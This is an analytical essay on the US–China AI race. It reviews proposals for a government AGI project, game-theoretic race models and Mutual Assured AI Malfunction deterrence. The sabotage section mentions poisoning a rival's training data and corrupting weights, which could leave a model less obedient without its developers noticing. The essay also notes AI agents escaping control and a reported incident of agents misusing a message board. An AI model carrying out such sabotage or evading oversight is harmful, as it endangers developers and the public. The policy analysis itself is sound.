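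The best argument for a government project is probably security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their model weights. A single project would also end the race among American companies, which fear one another as well as China. But the government could help guard the companies' data centers without taking over the companies, and a single project would give spies and saboteurs a single target.

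The president might not need a new law to start such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. A project that took most of the advanced chips would in effect stop everyone else from training frontier models. It is unclear whether a president could go that far without Congress or the courts.

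Security agencies have become deeply involved in AI since Aschenbrenner wrote, as he expected. But they have tested, restricted and bought AI companies' models rather than building their own superintelligence.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a project would be a good idea. After interviewing experts in AI safety and governance, she proposes seven features that would make one less dangerous:

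- Technical staff would have to report at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a model showed certain abilities. They would also have a protected channel for dissent.
- Work would stop at agreed risk thresholds, and both staff and leaders could call an emergency halt.
- Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to block the training of new models.
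- Internal auditors would check how managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division would follow rivals' progress and plan for crises such as a military threat or stolen weights.
- A research team would develop ways to verify an international agreement.
- The board would limit how far AI systems could take over the research.

The board would be the biggest break with the nuclear precedent. Oppenheimer's committee could only advise against the hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled it. But Congress would have to create the board before a crisis, and a president who thought China was weeks from superintelligence would probably ask Congress to remove its powers.

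For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system that carries critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster warnings would help, because an agent working at ten times human speed does about four days of work in nine and a half hours. In the July 2026 break-in, however, OpenAI employees saw agents misusing a message board weeks before the company understood what was happening, so slow transmission wasn't the main problem.

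She also wants the project's leaders to stay willing to abandon the race if alignment proves too difficult. Allison's Model II gives a reason to doubt they would, because an organization that Congress had funded to win a race would have budgets, routines and careers that depended on continuing it.

### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the two main assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act to survive. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

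The first is war, because China's leaders would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded if they thought it would make their nuclear deterrent useless. If they held back because they didn't understand the stakes, the United States would have nobody to race. They might also fail to notice the project, though data centers of that size are hard to hide. If they held back because they expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

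The same assumptions make a loss of control more likely and more damaging. A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. It would also have to improve very quickly to outpace its rivals, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a well-controlled system would give the few people in charge of it as much power over other Americans as over China.

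Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in their paper seems to print that last pair in reverse, but only this reading fits their definition.)

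Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is greater than one in nine, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

But the result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If it is 9 instead of 2, *p* has to exceed 50 percent. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A president confident that American engineers could control superintelligence might well put the payoff that high. Katzke and Futerman themselves give a similar example, in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing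 control, they will build it.

Verification may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI partly by its enormous data centers, but companies also build data centers that large to serve ordinary customers.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) disputes the assumption that AGI would automatically bring a decisive advantage, arguing that a state would still have to turn it into wealth or military power and might not always succeed. If so, the United States has less reason to race, and China has less reason to attack an American project.

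### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also opposes a new Manhattan Project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang picture a desert compound full of AI chips, where many of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They argue that China could see the compound by satellite and wouldn't wait for the project to succeed.

They think states can already deter one another from such projects through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence has to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals could escalate in five steps:

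1. They spy on the project.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with its training data, weights or chips.
3. They openly use cyberattacks on its cooling systems or power supply.
4. They attack its data centers physically, for example with missiles.
5. They threaten targets unrelated to AI, or begin wider hostilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a data center wouldn't solve the problem, because construction could take three to five times as long and insiders could still sabotage it. To prevent an accidental war, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, put large data centers far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

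MAIM is attractive for safety because it could slow everyone down without a treaty, but it might not stay stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI could make projects much harder to sabotage covertly. If cyberattacks also stopped working, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes.

Sabotage could also cause the misalignment it is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest poisoning a rival's data and corrupting its weights, and note that training is unpredictable enough to hide the sabotage. A saboteur couldn't be sure of weakening the model, which might stay just as capable but become less obedient without its developers noticing.

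If millions of superhuman agents already existed, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have failed. Attacks could still slow work on their successors, but destroying one data center wouldn't remove agents whose weights were stored in several others.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), gives another reason for caution. In its basic model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding AI "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes to the model makes the situation less stable, while adding shared dangers such as misalignment could make cooperation possible.

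Washington think tanks have started to recommend preparations for AGI. CNAS wants the United States to hold an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare plans to steal the technology if China gets it first. CNAS also recommends talks with China about AGI, which would be harder if China learned of those plans. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the country more resilient to whatever AI a rival develops, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

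### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

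A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability *d*, and the enmity *e*. The leader's choice follows in five steps:

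1. To overtake the leader, the other team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*.
2. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *d*, so overtaking is worth *s* − *d*.
3. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* when the leader's AI works and 0 otherwise, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average.
4. It therefore has no reason to overtake if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*. This simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.
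5. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

| Leader's safety | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lead of 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Lead of 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the enmity doubles, that chance rises to 75 percent, and the leader would have to double its lead to bring it back down to 50 percent.

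The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that each team decides only once and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The most important assumption for alignment is that any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a low enough score. Nobody knows whether that would be true of superhuman agents.

### What securitization would change

Treating AI as a matter of national survival could change several parts of this model at once. It would probably raise enmity, because officials would describe a rival's success as a catastrophe. Chip controls and better security might extend the leader's lead. A government project would reduce the number of teams, and classification would leave them knowing less about each other.

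Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk. The table shows their results for teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Situation | Teams | Enmity | What each team knows | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | 5 | 0.5 | Every team's capability | 45% |
| Two national projects | 2 | 0.5 | Every team's capability | 23% |
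| Two very hostile national projects | 2 | 1 | Every team's capability | 42% |
| Two very hostile, secret projects | 2 | 1 | Only its own capability | 33% |

Merging five teams into two cuts the risk in half, but nearly all of that benefit disappears if enmity doubles at the same time. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured enmity on this scale. Getting down to two teams would also be difficult. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

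Secrecy lowers the risk in this example because a capable team can't tell when a rival is close behind. But the model assumes that teams never misjudge each other, and the missile gap shows that governments do. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.5 should choose a safety level of 0.5, but it would choose 0.1 if its intelligence agencies wrongly told it that the lead was only 0.1.

### Luck, secrecy and the size of the lead

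In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It calls a race "decisive" if a small advantage nearly guarantees victory. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 62 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 5 and 99 percent at 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to win the race.

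Decisiveness also determines whether openness is safer than secrecy. If two states learn each other's capabilities, they may relax because one is far ahead, or cut safety measures to win because the race is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is riskier only in highly decisive races. AI might be such a race if developers could reliably make progress by buying more chips. If progress depended more on unpredictable discoveries, openness would probably be safer.

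Other models also cast doubt on secrecy. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace.

A longer lead might not help either. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, found that a larger gap between competitors reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. If that is right, chip controls could backfire when officials combine them with very hostile rhetoric.

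The history that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to support their model is less convincing. They argue that scientists kept publishing on nuclear fission while a bomb seemed uncertain and became secretive once it looked feasible. But Szilard was urging secrecy in early 1939, when a bomb was still very uncertain, so enmity toward Nazi Germany may explain the secrecy at least as well as decisiveness does.

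### When cooperation is possible

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND study, examines when two countries would agree to go slowly. In its model, each country chooses normal or accelerated development. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country does it, both face added danger.

Suppose being first is worth 100 points and being second is worth 20. A country that goes slowly while its rival accelerates has a 30 percent chance of being first. Accelerating alone then gains a country 16 points on average, before subtracting the harm shared by both countries.

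If the shared loss is 10 points, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 50 points instead of the 60 it would have if both went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 20, neither country wants to be the first to accelerate, so an agreement to go slowly can last. But a race can last too, because a country that slowed down alone would still suffer the shared loss and would be less likely to win. The two governments would need a way to check on each other before either could safely slow down.

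Abraham and colleagues assume both governments see the same risk. If Washington put the potential harm at 20 and Beijing at 10, Beijing would accelerate and Washington would then do the same. Evidence that superhuman agents were misaligned would therefore do much more good if it convinced both governments rather than just one.

In a longer version of the game, AGI might arrive in any round. If careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime, cooperation is easier when AGI is probably still far away. A population of agents that appeared within months would remove most of that incentive to cooperate. This is consistent with the Intelligence Rising games, in which no team about to deploy its most advanced AI chose to wait.

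### Experiments and lobbying

Real people don't follow these models exactly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people playing a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

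The researchers predicted that people would play more safely if the maximum risk was 90 percent than if it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe moves either. In an unplanned analysis, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 to 90 percent. The evidence that falling behind mattered is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect of race position was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

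Survey experiments only weakly support the idea that "arms race" language makes people careless about safety. In a 2018 experiment described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most messages about an arms race with China barely changed Americans' views. The exception was a warning about the risks of such a race, which led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

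A poll by the partisan America's New Majority Project found the opposite effect. After people considered the threat of a Chinese lead, 33 percent wanted AI development to go as fast as possible, up 14 points from when they first answered. But the poll apparently had no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answers for other reasons.

More recent surveys suggest that the public would be hard to win over to a reckless race:

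- Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI.
- In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.
- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in seven countries favored safety over innovation and international rules over national ones. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing.

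But the president and his advisers, not the public, would make the first decisions in a crisis. These experiments didn't test how such officials respond to talk of a race.

Officials often hear that kind of talk, partly from companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and argues that companies and politicians use such warnings to present safety rules as a threat to national security. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

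That is an exaggeration. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The House passed the ban, but it never became law. Abiri shows that companies made this argument, but it is much harder to show that the argument changed what officials did, since many already opposed regulation.

People have also cited the Chinese threat in support of different policies. Companies have used it to argue that the government should stay out of AI development, while the US-China commission used it to propose a government program. Both are arguments for prioritizing speed, so acting on either could leave less time for alignment.
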